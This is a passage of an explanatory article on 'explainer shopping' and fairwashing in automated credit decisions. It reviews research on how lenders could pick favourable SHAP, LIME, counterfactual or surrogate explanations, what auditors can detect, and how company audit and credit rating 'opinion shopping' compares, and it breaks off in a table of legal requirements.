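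It is also much easier to prove cherry-picking than to rule it out. Under the stated rule, one admissible explanation with a better score is enough to prove it. To rule it out, the auditor would have to check every explanation the provider's procedure could have produced. If the procedure is random, another run might produce a new one. The number of possible explanations is finite, because computers store numbers with limited precision, but there are usually far too many to check.

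### What recipients can learn from explanations alone

An applicant or journalist generally has even less information. Several refused applicants might pool their letters without knowing anything about the lender's model, method or selection rule.

In this situation, Hinns and colleagues prove that cherry-picking is undetectable if there are no restrictions on the models, methods or rule. If every conceivable model and method is allowed, some combination of them will produce each possible explanation, so every possible explanation is admissible. To show that a letter was properly chosen, the applicants would have to show that no admissible explanation ranks higher under a rule they do not know, and no general procedure can do this.

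These assumptions are extreme because they allow methods that ignore the model and print the same sentence for everybody, which no regulator would accept. The proof shows that letters alone are not enough, but it does not measure how much an auditor would gain from knowing, for example, that the lender used one of three common methods.

Restricting the possible models can let an auditor detect some false accounts. Suppose a lender says it uses a linear scorecard, which adds up points for each factor, but its pooled letters imply that it approves women only if they earn more than €50,000 and men only if they earn less. A scorecard can add or subtract points for income, but it cannot do one for women and the other for men unless it has a separate entry for the combination of sex and income. If it has no such entry, the lender must have misdescribed its model or the way it produced the explanations.

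Hinns and colleagues state the general result using the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure of how complicated a pattern a family of models can reproduce. It is the largest number of cases for which the family contains a model matching each possible combination of yes-or-no decisions. If a set of explanations implies a pattern too complicated for the stated family, at least one of them cannot have come from the stated procedure.

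The exception has some practical relevance because retail banks have long used simple scorecards, although neither the EU's data protection law nor its AI Act requires models to be simple. But it lets an auditor detect only explanations that contradict the claimed model. A lender that selects among true explanations of a real scorecard creates no contradiction. In the earlier example of a score that just adds missed payments and inquiries, changing the reference profile alone changed the main reason.

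Pooled letters could be more useful for detecting a provider that gives some groups worse advice. For instance, the applicants could compare how much extra income the lender told men and women to earn. They would need to compare people with similar original scores, because someone far below the approval line needs a larger change whatever the lender's motives. But the letters seldom include those scores.

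### How far the results apply to LIME and SHAP

The experiments by Hinns and colleagues used one dataset, one type of model and mainly one version of DiCE. That version picks its changes at random and does little to optimise them, so its results vary more than those of a careful search would. A provider using a deterministic method could not attribute an odd result to the random seed.

The random variation in feature attributions depends on the software. Taking more samples reduces it in SHAP, and with few features a lender can calculate the values exactly. An auditor who has the model, the reference profile and the settings can then expect to get the same figures as the lender, and any discrepancy needs explaining.

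The definition of cherry-picking is harder to apply to attributions because it requires a rule for ranking the candidate explanations. Counterfactuals have obvious ranking rules, such as fewest changes or smallest distance. But a lender that runs SHAP with three reference profiles gets three sets of figures and usually has no stated rule for ranking them. It could rank them by a test of faithfulness, but choosing the test after seeing the results would be another form of omission.

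Leaving out an unfavourable result is therefore easy here too. A lender could try two reference profiles, keep the more convenient result and give the auditor a complete and accurate account of how it calculated that result. Exact arithmetic would make the account more convincing without revealing that the lender had tried the other profile.

People who have only the decisions and attributions often also cannot tell whether the attributions are accurate. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, studied explanations that describe a model's behaviour in a small region around each person. LIME and gradient-based methods leave this region implicit, while Anchors specifies it by giving a range for each feature.

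To check such an explanation, an auditor can look for other people who fall within its region and see whether the decisions they received match what it predicts. This can work if the region is reasonably large, but a small region may contain too few people. Suppose a region covers half the population on each of 20 unrelated features. Only about one person in a million falls within it on all 20, so even the records of 100,000 applicants would probably contain no one to compare. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that an auditor needs more data as the regions shrink, and they argue that with many features the regions are often too small for the check to be practical.

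They conclude that auditors need more access to the model, and that groups of users cannot carry out the check from decisions and explanations alone when there are many features. Their result does not cover SHAP, because SHAP values do not correspond to a definite region or a simple rule within it. Passing the check would not rule out shopping either, since a shopped explanation can be accurate.

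### What internal records can add

The Citibank case shows how statistics and internal records can prove different things. The CFPB compared applicants whom the bank's staff had reviewed by hand, and found that staff refused those with the targeted surnames more often than similar people with other names. That analysis supported the finding of discrimination but could not show how staff had chosen the reasons in the letters, as internal messages did. In one 2018 email, an employee asked managers how to record the reason for a refusal, because staff could not tell customers that it was "because they are in Glendale", a Californian city with many of the targeted applicants.

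The most useful records for detecting explainer shopping would show the order of events. A computer log might show that an analyst ran SHAP with three reference profiles an hour after an applicant complained, and that the lender sent the third result. A dated settings file might show that someone removed gender from the permitted features the day after it first appeared in a draft letter. An auditor could not reconstruct either record from the letter or the final version of the code.

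A log of several explanations does not prove a bad motive, since honest analysts often run several methods too. An auditor would also need evidence from a message or a witness of why the firm preferred one result. A dated rule that the analyst followed in every case would be good evidence in the firm's favour.

Firms can keep incriminating discussions out of the record. The CFPB found that supervisors and trainers at Citibank told staff not to discuss their use of surnames and addresses in writing or on recorded phone lines. Someone who heard such an instruction can report it even if no document mentions it. The Massachusetts Attorney General's settlement with Earnest required the company to let anyone there report concerns about algorithmic bias internally without repercussions.

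The settlement also requires Earnest to keep an inventory of its lending models, with their data, settings and dates of use, and to store each application's inputs, prediction and outcome. With those records, an examiner could identify the model used to refuse an applicant and test whether the reasons in her letter were accurate. But the required records do not include explanations that staff generated and decided not to send, which an examiner would need to discover that the company had shopped for a favourable one.

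## Fairwashing: a fair-looking explanation of an unfair model

*Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) introduced that term for making an unfair model appear fair. In the paper's hypothetical case, a group of people complain that a company's model treated them unfairly and ask how it decided. The company keeps the model secret and gives them a much simpler stand-in (a surrogate model), such as a short list of if-then rules, that reaches the same decision in most cases. If the complainants or a regulator find no bias in the stand-in, they may conclude that the real model is fair too. Unlike LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals, the stand-in is a global explanation, which describes how the model decides in general.

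Fairwashing requires an unfair model, but explainer shopping can occur with a lawful one. A lender that discriminates against nobody may still prefer its letters to cite missed payments rather than short credit histories, perhaps because fewer applicants dispute that reason. The two practices overlap when a firm with an unfair model looks at several explanations and picks the fairest-looking one. Aïvodji and colleagues did this in their experiments, choosing a stand-in model from many candidates.

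### How a close match can look fairer

Researchers measure how well a stand-in matches the model by its fidelity:

fidelity = cases where the stand-in and the model agree ÷ all cases

There are many measures of unfairness. The one these studies use most is the demographic parity gap, which for a lender is

gap = | approval rate for one group − approval rate for the other |

A firm might want to conceal a gap between groups, even though the gap alone does not prove unlawful discrimination. The groups may differ in their repayment records.

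Suppose a lender's model approves 300 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women, a gap of 20 percentage points. A stand-in makes the same decision for 900 of these 1,000 people, a fidelity of 90%. It refuses 50 men whom the model approved and approves 50 women whom the model refused, so it approves 250 men and 250 women and has no gap.

High fidelity protects a small group even less. If the same lender had 900 male and 100 female applicants, with the same approval rates, the model would approve 40 women. A stand-in that approved 20 more women and matched the model's decisions for everyone else would have no gap and a fidelity of 98%.

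The same arithmetic limits how much of a model's gap a stand-in can hide. The two gaps can differ by at most the share of cases on which the stand-in and the model disagree, divided by the smaller group's share of all cases. With two equal groups and 95% fidelity, the limit is 0.05 ÷ 0.5, or 10 points. If the smaller group makes up a tenth of the applicants, the limit is 50 points, which rules out very little.

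A stand-in can also look fair because it does not mention sex or race, even when it matches every decision of an unfair model. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) proved this with two features that always have the same value. The model uses the prohibited feature and the stand-in uses the permitted one, so their decisions are always the same. But the stand-in then has the same gap in approval rates between groups as the model, so anyone who compared those rates would still find it.

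### How large the risk is

In 2019, Aïvodji and colleagues explained random forest models with short rule lists. On Adult, a census dataset, the rule list they chose agreed with the model in 90.8% of cases and had a gap of 5.8 points, compared with 13 for the model. On records of criminal defendants in Florida, the chosen list reduced the gap from 17 points to 8 but agreed with the model in only 74.8% of cases. A regulator might well reject an explanation that disagrees with the model about one defendant in four.

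They also looked for explanations of individual decisions. For each of 2,634 women whom the Adult model had classed as low earners, they sought rules that gave her the same result but treated men and women with similar records more equally. They found rules with no gap for every woman at the setting that put the most weight on fairness. Fidelity is a very weak check here because the rules have to match the model on only one decision.

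Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, measured the risk more widely, using four datasets, four types of model and four measures of unfairness. The table shows the fidelity they achieved with logistic regression stand-ins that were less than half as unfair as the model. The fidelity figures apply to all four measures of unfairness, but the middle column gives only the demographic parity gap.

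| Dataset and groups compared | Gap in the models' decisions | Fidelity of the fairer stand-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Adult: men and women | 16–17 points | Above 92% |
| Bank marketing: people aged 30–60 and others | 9–10 points | Above 96% |
| COMPAS: African-American and white defendants | 24–28 points | Above 81% |
| Default Credit: men and women | 2–3 points | Above 90% |

Making the stand-ins look fairer reduced their fidelity only slightly compared with stand-ins built without that aim. The results for Default Credit, a dataset of Taiwanese credit card users, are the closest to lending but the least informative, because the models' gap was so small that halving it hid only about a point. The Adult results are stronger evidence because the stand-ins hid about 8 points.

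A more direct measure of the risk is the range of unfairness across a Rashomon set of explanations, the stand-ins that match the model about equally well. A firm can choose one that appears completely fair if their gaps extend down to zero, but it has no fair-looking option if all the gaps are close to the model's own. Aïvodji and colleagues calculated this range at fidelities from 70% to 98% and found it wider on Adult than on COMPAS. A regulator who had the model's decisions could do the same calculation before accepting an explanation. If the range were wide, she would know that a fair-looking stand-in is weak evidence that the model is fair.

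In the 2019 experiments, stand-ins tended to have slightly lower fidelity on new people, which suggested one way to catch a firm. In the 2021 study, however, stand-ins performed about as well on new cases as on the original ones, and only a fraction showed a large drop. A firm could therefore reuse one explanation for later complaints, and an auditor who tested it on a second group would usually notice nothing. But both groups in the study were random samples, whereas real complainants would mostly be people the firm had refused. A stand-in that fit them well might fit other applicants less well.

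Aïvodji and colleagues also tested whether a stand-in for one model would work for another, as it might have to after the firm updated its system. In their main example, a stand-in agreed with a neural network in 95% of Adult cases, and with three other types of model in 93–95%. This is limited evidence because the models were only slightly less fair than the stand-in was required to be. Men's and women's false positive rates differed by about 6 points in the models, and the researchers allowed a difference of up to 5 points in the stand-in. In some other combinations, the stand-in did not work for the other model.

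Explanations of single decisions are not necessarily safer. Other researchers have shown that a dishonest firm can make its model look fairer than it is in LIME and SHAP explanations.

### Whether misleading explanations raise trust

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether such explanations would persuade people who knew something about the subject. They asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use in bail decisions. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender, and to include earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that did the opposite. They randomly assigned 41 of the students to see either the model itself or one of three explanations of it, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

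| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second explanation | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third explanation | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

All the students judged the same model, but their trust depended mainly on whether the explanation they saw mentioned race and gender. A firm could have truthfully described any of the three explanations as more than 97% accurate.

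Lakkaraju and Bastani report that the third explanation made students 9.8 times as likely to trust the model. That multiple is unreliable because only about ten students saw each version, and the 9.1% baseline is one student in eleven. If one more of those eleven had trusted the model, the multiple would have been about half as large. But roughly 10% of students trusted the model when the explanation showed race and gender, compared with 70–88% when it didn't, and a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

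Six other students explored the model interactively, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it. This suggests that people are harder to mislead when they can ask their own questions, although six is a very small sample. Refused applicants seldom get to explore a model this way.

### Comparing errors across groups

Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, proposed detecting fairwashing by checking whether a stand-in's errors, meaning any disagreements with the model, differ between groups. For the lender with 500 male and 500 female applicants, the table compares the earlier stand-in with an honest one of equal fidelity.

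| | Model | Fairwashed stand-in | Honest stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men approved | 300 | 250 | 290 |
| Women approved | 200 | 250 | 210 |
| Gap | 20 points | 0 points | 16 points |
| Fidelity | – | 90% | 90% |
| Approves men the model approved | – | 83% | 90% |
| Approves women the model approved | – | 100% | 90% |
| Approves men the model refused | – | 0% | 10% |
| Approves women the model refused | – | 17% | 10% |

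The honest stand-in makes errors at the same rates for men and women. The fairwashed stand-in makes errors only against men or in favour of women, which closes the gap.

The honest stand-in also understates the gap, at 16 points instead of 20. Shamsabadi and colleagues proved that this always happens when an imperfect stand-in has the same error rates in both groups:

stand-in's gap = model's gap × (T − F)

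T is the share of the model's approvals that the stand-in also approves, and F is the share of the model's refusals that the stand-in approves. In this example, the stand-in's gap is 20 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 16, so an auditor cannot treat every understated gap as a sign of dishonesty.

Their detector combines the differences between the groups' error rates into one number and flags the stand-in when that number exceeds a threshold. In one test on COMPAS, halving the stand-in's gap made the number four times as large. The researchers also considered a firm that knew about the detector and looked for the fairest stand-in that the detector wouldn't flag. For a COMPAS model with a gap of 21.4 points, a stand-in with no gap went unflagged at a threshold of 0.2. At 0.1, the smallest gap that went unflagged was 10.7 points, so the firm could still hide half of the model's unfairness. A lower threshold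 would let the firm hide less but could also flag honest stand-ins, especially if one group were small and hard to model.

The detector covers only yes-or-no decisions and the demographic parity gap. It requires the model's decisions and each person's group, which are enough for an auditor to calculate the model's gap directly. The detector is therefore more useful for showing that an explanation was dishonest than for finding out whether the model is unfair. It would not expose explainer shopping by a lender whose model has no gap to conceal.

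Shamsabadi and colleagues proved only the result about understated gaps, and their own detector relies on a model's outputs. In their survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) cite this work as evidence for a broader, more pessimistic claim that no method relying on a model's outputs can certify that its explanations are fair, even with unlimited data. They also sketch a proof of this claim, but it assumes a model that behaves fairly when the auditor tests it and unfairly with real applicants.

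### What an audit can guarantee when a firm alters its answers

A firm can mislead an auditor even if she ignores its explanations, by giving her different answers from those it gives its customers. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) studied an auditor who compares the firm's answers with those she would expect from an honest firm. They proved that a firm that knows her expectations can always find answers that look both fair and honest, so checking the model against a public dataset, which the firm can also see, gives no protection.

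One proposal is for the auditor to test the firm on a private set of cases for which she knows the right answers. A firm that changes many answers to appear fair will usually make more mistakes than a good model should. Suppose the auditor accepts an error rate of up to 20% and the firm's real model has a rate of 15%. If every changed answer adds an error, the firm can change only 5% of its answers, which hides at most 10 percentage points of a gap between two groups of equal size.

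This approach is harder to use in lending. Nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid, and repayment is difficult to predict, so the auditor would have to tolerate many errors. The firm could use that tolerance to hide more.

An auditor can also compare the firm's answers with a second source of information about its decisions. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) tested this on the Adult dataset and reports a 57%, 70% or 80% chance of detection, depending on which of three kinds of manipulation was used. If the firm supplies the records for the audit, it may choose ones that make its model look fair. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) examines statistical tests that can reveal this by comparing the firm's sample with the original data.

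A firm might instead pass an honest audit and then change its model. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much the gap could grow if the new model had to repeat the old one's decisions only for the people the auditor had checked. In the worst case, the increase is at least

(N − B) ÷ s

N is the number of people whose decisions the firm could reverse to widen the gap, B is the number the auditor can check, and s is the size of the larger group. For the lender with 500 men and 500 women, N is 400, the 200 refused men plus the 200 approved women. Even if the auditor checked the 100 most useful cases, the gap could grow by (400 − 100) ÷ 500, or 60 percentage points, from 20 to 80.

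Lenders are unlikely to want a gap that large, and few models could produce one while repeating every audited decision. The formula assumes a model that can fit any pattern of decisions. In Verma and colleagues' experiments, ordinary models had much less freedom, and a logistic regression model on COMPAS had very little once the auditor had checked about 50 people. The calculation also assumes a single audit, so it does not apply if the auditor returns to test the model in use.

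An auditor who suspects manipulation may gain more from access to a model's internal calculations than from checking more cases. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated developers who sometimes gave the auditor a model's answer to the wrong case. Access to the internal calculations, particularly the network's early layers, helped the auditor most in spotting these false answers. More data and computing power helped more when the task was to estimate a gap between groups. Many lending models are built from decision trees, which have no such layers, so the finding about access does not apply to them directly.

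## Opinion shopping in company audits and credit ratings

Nobody has measured how often firms shop for explanations, but researchers have studied two older markets, in which companies choose their auditors and bond issuers choose the agencies that rate their bonds. Competent auditors or agencies can reach different opinions from the same facts, and the public usually sees only the opinion the company chose.

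### How a company shops for an audit opinion

Most auditors' reports are "clean", meaning the auditor considers the accounts fair and has no serious warning to add. Companies most want to avoid the warning called a going-concern opinion, in which the auditor expresses substantial doubt that the company can stay in business over the next year. Such an opinion can lower the share price and make it harder to raise money.

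A company that expects this warning can replace its auditor with one less likely to give it. It can also shop by keeping a lenient auditor because a new one would probably be stricter. Choi, Chung and colleagues (2014), in *Auditor Switching for Opinion Shopping, and Subsequent Audit Quality and Audit Fee*, distinguish two motives for switching. Managers may sincerely think their auditor is too pessimistic and look for one with a different view, or they may want one who will give in to pressure. Either motive can lead to the same clean report, but an auditor who gives in to pressure will probably tolerate other faults in the accounts too.

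### Why the raw figures mislead

Early American studies compared the old auditor's last opinion with the new auditor's first. They found that opinions did not generally improve after the switch, and some researchers concluded that opinion shopping was futile. Figures from Choi and colleagues for American companies after 2003 give the same impression.

| Last year's opinion and this year's result | Kept auditor | Changed auditor |
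|---|---|---|
| Going-concern opinion, then another | 84% | 82% |
| Clean opinion, then a going-concern opinion | 5% | 11% |

Changing auditors after a warning seems to have made almost no difference to the next opinion, and companies that changed after a clean report received worse opinions than those that stayed. But companies in financial trouble change auditors more often, and their old auditors might have been even more likely to issue a warning. Finding out whether switching helped requires comparing the opinion a company received with the one it would have received if it had made the opposite choice.

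Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, estimated those missing opinions for British companies from 1988 to 1994. He first fitted a model that predicts an unfavourable opinion from the previous year's opinion, the company's finances and whether it changed auditors. The model allows new auditors to respond to the same facts differently from established ones. It therefore gives every company two probabilities of an unfavourable opinion, p₀ if it keeps its auditor and p₁ if it hires a new one. He then tested whether the gap between them predicts which companies switch:

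Probability of switching = Φ(θ₀ + θ₁(p₀ − p₁) + θ₂Z)

Z stands for other influences on the decision, such as the company's size and growth. Φ is the normal distribution function, which turns a score into a probability. A positive θ₁ means that companies tend to switch when a new auditor is more likely to be lenient. Lennox found a strong effect of this kind. The British companies would have received unfavourable opinions more often if they had made the opposite choices about switching.

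Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, repeated the test on American data from 1996 to 1998, covering 18,445 decisions to keep an auditor and 828 dismissals. After a clean opinion, new auditors were slightly more likely than existing auditors to issue an unfavourable opinion (raising the model's score by 0.17). After an unfavourable opinion, they were much less likely to issue another (lowering the score by 0.68). If a company had a 50% chance of a second unfavourable opinion from its current auditor, switching would cut that chance to about 25%, while a company with a clean opinion and a 5% chance of an unfavourable one would raise its chance to about 7% by switching.

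The estimate of θ₁ was 1.77, more than six times its standard error. In 142 of the 828 dismissals (17%), the model predicted that a new auditor would be more lenient, with the chance of an unfavourable opinion falling by an average of 18 percentage points. In the other 686, switching raised that chance by an average of 1.7 points. Across all 828, switching therefore lowered the chance by less than 2 points on average, which explains why simple comparisons found no benefit.

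The 17% figure is a rough estimate. Lennox attributes a dismissal to opinion shopping whenever the model predicts a benefit, regardless of the managers' motives. Of the 163 companies that gave a reason for the dismissal, 55 cited lower fees. The model also omits facts that managers and auditors know. For example, a company recovering from a bad year might attract a new auditor and deserve a clean opinion.

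The timing of the dismissals makes shopping more plausible. The dismissals Lennox classed as opinion shopping came an average of 49 days before the end of the financial year, compared with 105 days for the rest. Managers who wait can better predict what their current auditor will conclude.

### Later findings on audits

The same research team later examined American companies with losses or negative operating cash flow. The American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019) summarises the results, which cover 11,628 company-years. An estimated 57% of the companies shopped for opinions. Of the shoppers, 16% received going-concern opinions, compared with 28% of the others.

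The researchers counted any decision to keep or change auditors that fitted the pattern for avoiding a warning, so the figures do not show that 57% of companies deliberately sought a lenient auditor. A company choosing at random would make the favourable choice half the time, and one that kept its auditor out of habit could count as a shopper. The difference between 16% and 28% also follows partly from this definition.

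Later outcomes are more informative. Among 142 companies that filed for bankruptcy, 45% of the shoppers had received clean opinions, compared with 19% of the others. The method sorts companies partly by their previous opinion, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Shoppers that changed auditors also had more misstatements in their accounts, but those that kept their auditors did not.

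Choi and colleagues (2014) found that companies which switched auditors to get a better opinion had poorer-quality accounts the following year and paid their new auditors more. They concluded that these companies had found less independent auditors. Higher fees alone would be weak evidence, because an auditor may charge more for a risky client, but the decline in quality also suggests that the new auditors were less independent. DeFond and Zhang also concluded that companies which switch look for auditors who will allow self-serving accounting estimates.

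Shopping can also lead to a better-informed opinion. *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (2019) examined American companies that switched offices within the same audit firm between 2000 and 2017. Switching helped companies avoid going-concern opinions, but successful shopping was more common among companies at low risk of bankruptcy. They tended to choose offices that seldom issued false alarms, and their later accounts were of higher quality than those of companies whose shopping had failed. According to the Smith School of Business' *Shopping for a Pretty Picture or An Accurate One?*, the companies often chose larger offices with relevant expertise.

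The results also vary with the market and with whether companies shop between audit firms or between partners within a firm. Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022), in *Opinion-shopping*, used Lennox's method in Spain and found successful shopping between firms but not between partners. An earlier study had found successful shopping between partners in China.

### How publishing the best rating creates bias

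Credit ratings show more clearly how selection can mislead even when every opinion is honest. *Ratings shopping and asset complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models an issuer that obtains several ratings of the same asset and publishes only the most favourable. In the model, each agency's rating is unbiased, meaning its errors average zero, but the published ratings are too high on average.

Suppose the asset's true quality is q, and each rating equals q plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of σ. If two agencies rate the asset, the higher rating is the average of the two plus half the gap between them. The average is correct in expectation, and the expected gap is 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ, so the higher rating exceeds q by about 0.56σ on average. Choosing the highest of more ratings increases the bias.

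Agencies may also share data and assumptions, which makes their errors correlated. If the correlation between any two errors is ρ, each error can be written as

error = σ × (√ρ × C + √(1 − ρ) × U)

C is the part all agencies share, and U is the part specific to one agency. Both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Since C raises or lowers every rating equally, the issuer can gain only from differences in U, and the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). The table gives the bias in units of σ.

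| Ratings obtained | Independent errors | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 1.27 | 0.90 | 0.63 |

Correlation between the agencies' ratings reduces the bias from selecting among them, but it does not make the ratings more accurate. If all the agencies make the same optimistic assumption about house prices, the issuer gains little by shopping and every rating is still wrong.

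Skreta and Veldkamp emphasise the complexity of the asset, which determines σ, the standard deviation of the agencies' errors. If σ is 0.2 rating grades for a simple bond, publishing the best of three ratings adds about 0.17 of a grade. If σ is 2 grades for a complicated security, it adds about 1.7. Shopping may not be worth the trouble for the bond but could be very profitable for the security.

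Investors could correct the bias if they knew how many ratings the issuer had obtained. If the ratings' errors were independent, an investor who knew that a rating was the best of three could subtract 0.85σ and get an estimate more precise than a single rating. But an investor who sees only one rating cannot tell how many the issuer obtained.

More competition between agencies could make the problem worse by giving issuers more ratings to choose from. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* found that as Fitch expanded, ratings from the two dominant agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), rose and became worse at predicting default. Shopping could contribute to this pattern, but so could agencies lowering their standards to keep customers.

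### Shopping by issuers and catering by agencies

Researchers call it catering when an agency adjusts its rating to please the issuer. In *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) studied collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) to try to distinguish catering from shopping. CDOs are securities backed by a pool of debts and divided into tranches, which bear losses in a fixed order. The safest tranches usually had AAA ratings, the highest available.

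Griffin and colleagues found that tranches rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those with a single AAA rating. Shopping alone cannot explain this. If agencies rated honestly and issuers only selected among the results, tranches with two AAA ratings should have been safer, because a single rating might have been the only favourable one the issuer could get. Investors seem to have reasoned this way, since they paid more for tranches with two ratings.

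They also found that an agency was more likely to raise a rating above its own model's result when its competitor used more lenient assumptions. Later downgrades reflected these adjustments, so the adjustments do not seem to have added useful information that the models had missed. The findings do not rule out shopping altogether, since agencies have a reason to cater to issuers who can go elsewhere.

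Owlett (2016) repeated the comparison in a student thesis, using CDOs issued after the financial crisis. This time tranches with two ratings had fewer downgrades than those with one, as the shopping theory predicts. Many more CDOs had only one rating, and the two agencies disagreed less often when both rated a deal. Owlett suggests that issuers were sounding out agencies informally before requesting a formal rating, in which case the unfavourable opinions would not have been published.

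Catering could also happen with explanations, because some lenders buy explanation software from outside companies. A vendor that wanted to keep its customers could choose default settings that seldom produce reasons that are awkward for the lender. The lender could then use one product consistently and never compare two explanations of the same refusal.

### Disclosure, oversight and assignment

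The United States requires listed companies to explain a change of auditor publicly on Form 8-K, under Item 4.01, within four business days, according to the law firm Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*. Under Item 304 of Regulation S-K, a set of federal disclosure rules, the company must say whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed, and whether the auditor's reports in the past two years contained certain unfavourable opinions. The company must also report disagreements with the auditor from its last two financial years and the period up to the auditor's departure, according to guidance from the staff of the SEC, the US securities regulator. The former auditor then writes a letter saying whether it agrees with the company's account.

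Item 304 also requires a company to disclose whether, before the switch, it consulted the new auditor about an accounting question or the opinion the auditor might give. In a 2008 filing reproduced by PLI, a legal education organisation, a company that had hired PricewaterhouseCoopers stated that it had held no such consultation. The rule applies only to the auditor the company hired, so a company that asked other firms and disliked their answers would not have to name them under this provision.

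Disclosure raises the cost of opinion shopping. Lennox cites evidence that share prices fell when companies reported disagreements with departing auditors. He expected shopping to be less likely in the United States than in Britain, where companies did not have to notify the stock exchange of a change of auditor, but he still found it in the American data. Disclosure therefore did not eliminate the practice, though his finding does not show how common it would have been without the rules. A company can also avoid disclosure by moving to another office of the same audit firm.

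Another safeguard is the audit committee, a group of directors who oversee the company's auditing. In Lennox's American sample, committees approved 38% of the auditor dismissals he classed as opinion shopping and 65% of the others. Further tests suggested that many of the committees that had not approved had actively disapproved rather than stayed out of the decision. The companies dismissed the auditors anyway, and independent directors were more likely to leave committees that had disapproved of shopping.

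The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made audit committees directly responsible for hiring auditors and created a new regulator for the profession. A study summarised by the American Accounting Association found that opinion shopping fell sharply from 2004 to 2006 and then returned to its earlier level. The researchers suggest that regulators might need to help choose the new auditor when a company switches.

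Regulators have also considered requiring companies to change auditors at fixed intervals. This would stop managers from choosing when to switch, but they could still choose the replacement. New auditors know less about the company. Lennox's *Bankruptcy, Auditor Switching and Audit Failure*, which used British data from 1987 to 1994, found that this made their reports less accurate, so compulsory rotation could have the same effect.

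For credit ratings, the nearest equivalent to Item 304 is disclosure of preliminary ratings, which agencies give before the issuer decides whom to hire. In 2009 the SEC proposed that issuers should disclose preliminary ratings from agencies they did not use, but it did not adopt the proposal. European Union rules require agencies to disclose which issuers or securities they reviewed at this stage, even if the issuer hired another agency. Knowing how many agencies an issuer approached would help investors allow for selection. But disclosure would miss the informal contact that Owlett suspects, as well as cases where an issuer can predict an agency's rating from its published criteria without contacting it.

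A more drastic proposal is for an independent body to assign the agency. If an issuer can get only one rating and cannot choose who gives it, the bias in the table is zero. The agency also has less reason to cater to the issuer, who cannot reward it with future business. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to rate complex securities such as CDOs. The final Dodd-Frank Act instead required the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC published its report in 2012 without adopting the system.

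The case for assignment therefore rests mainly on theory. Assignment removes the bias that comes from letting issuers choose their agency, but it leaves the error in a single rating, and an agency with guaranteed work may have less reason to improve. The assigning body could give more work to agencies with better records, but defaults on highly rated securities are rare, so it might need years of data to learn which agencies are more accurate.

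### How far the comparison applies to explanations

The best-of-n calculation applies most directly to explanations that vary with the random seed. Suppose a sampled version of SHAP attributes 2 points of a woman's risk score to her sex on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between runs. A lender that runs it six times and keeps the lowest figure can expect to report about 1.4. Using more samples per run would bring that figure closer to 2, because the results would vary less between runs.

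The calculation fits less well when the lender switches between methods or reference profiles. Two agencies rating a bond are estimating the same risk, so their errors can be measured against the same true value. Baseline Shapley and one-at-a-time replacement measure different things, so averaging their results would not necessarily come closer to the real reason for a refusal.

Later events can also reveal inflated ratings and audit opinions. Griffin and colleagues could use defaults, and auditing researchers could use bankruptcies and corrected accounts. One default is weak evidence about a particular rating, so researchers have to compare many ratings. No later event shows whether missed payments or a short credit history was the better reason to give a refused applicant. Reapplying after following the lender's advice would not settle this, because the explanation Bob selected also worked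 for Alice.

Shopping for an explanation also takes much less time and money than shopping for an auditor. A company that changes auditors has to find a new one, pay for it to learn the business and announce the switch. In Lennox's American sample, companies dismissed their auditors in only 4.3% of cases. An analyst can change a setting and run an explanation program again in minutes. The gain from extra attempts grows slowly, since the expected best of 100 independent draws is 2.5 standard deviations above average, about twice the figure for six. But even a small gain may be worthwhile when each attempt takes so little time and money.

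A dismissed auditor knows what it was going to report and can contradict the company's account of the dismissal. A rating agency may suspect why it lost a deal. But when an analyst discards an explanation, nobody outside the firm knows it existed, so a rule modelled on Item 304 would have to rely on the firm's own records.

An examiner of explanations would in one respect have an easier task than Lennox, who had to estimate what another auditor would have concluded. With the lender's model, she can run the other explanation methods and see the results. If the lender used different methods for different applicants, she could test whether it tended to switch when its usual method gave an awkward reason. Like Bob's auditor, she would still miss a lender that had settled on one method after seeing the results.

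## What the law now requires of an explanation

American credit law and two European Union laws require firms to explain some automated decisions. All three require accuracy in some form, but none prescribes a method for producing the explanation. An examiner who proved that a lender picked an explanation because it was convenient would still have to show that the lender broke a rule.

| | US credit law | EU data protection law | EU AI Act |
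|---|---|---|---|
| Provision | Equal Credit Opportunity Act; Regulation B, section 1002.9 | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15(1)(h) | Article 86 |
| Who must explain | The lender | The organisation responsible for the data processing | The organisation using the AI system |
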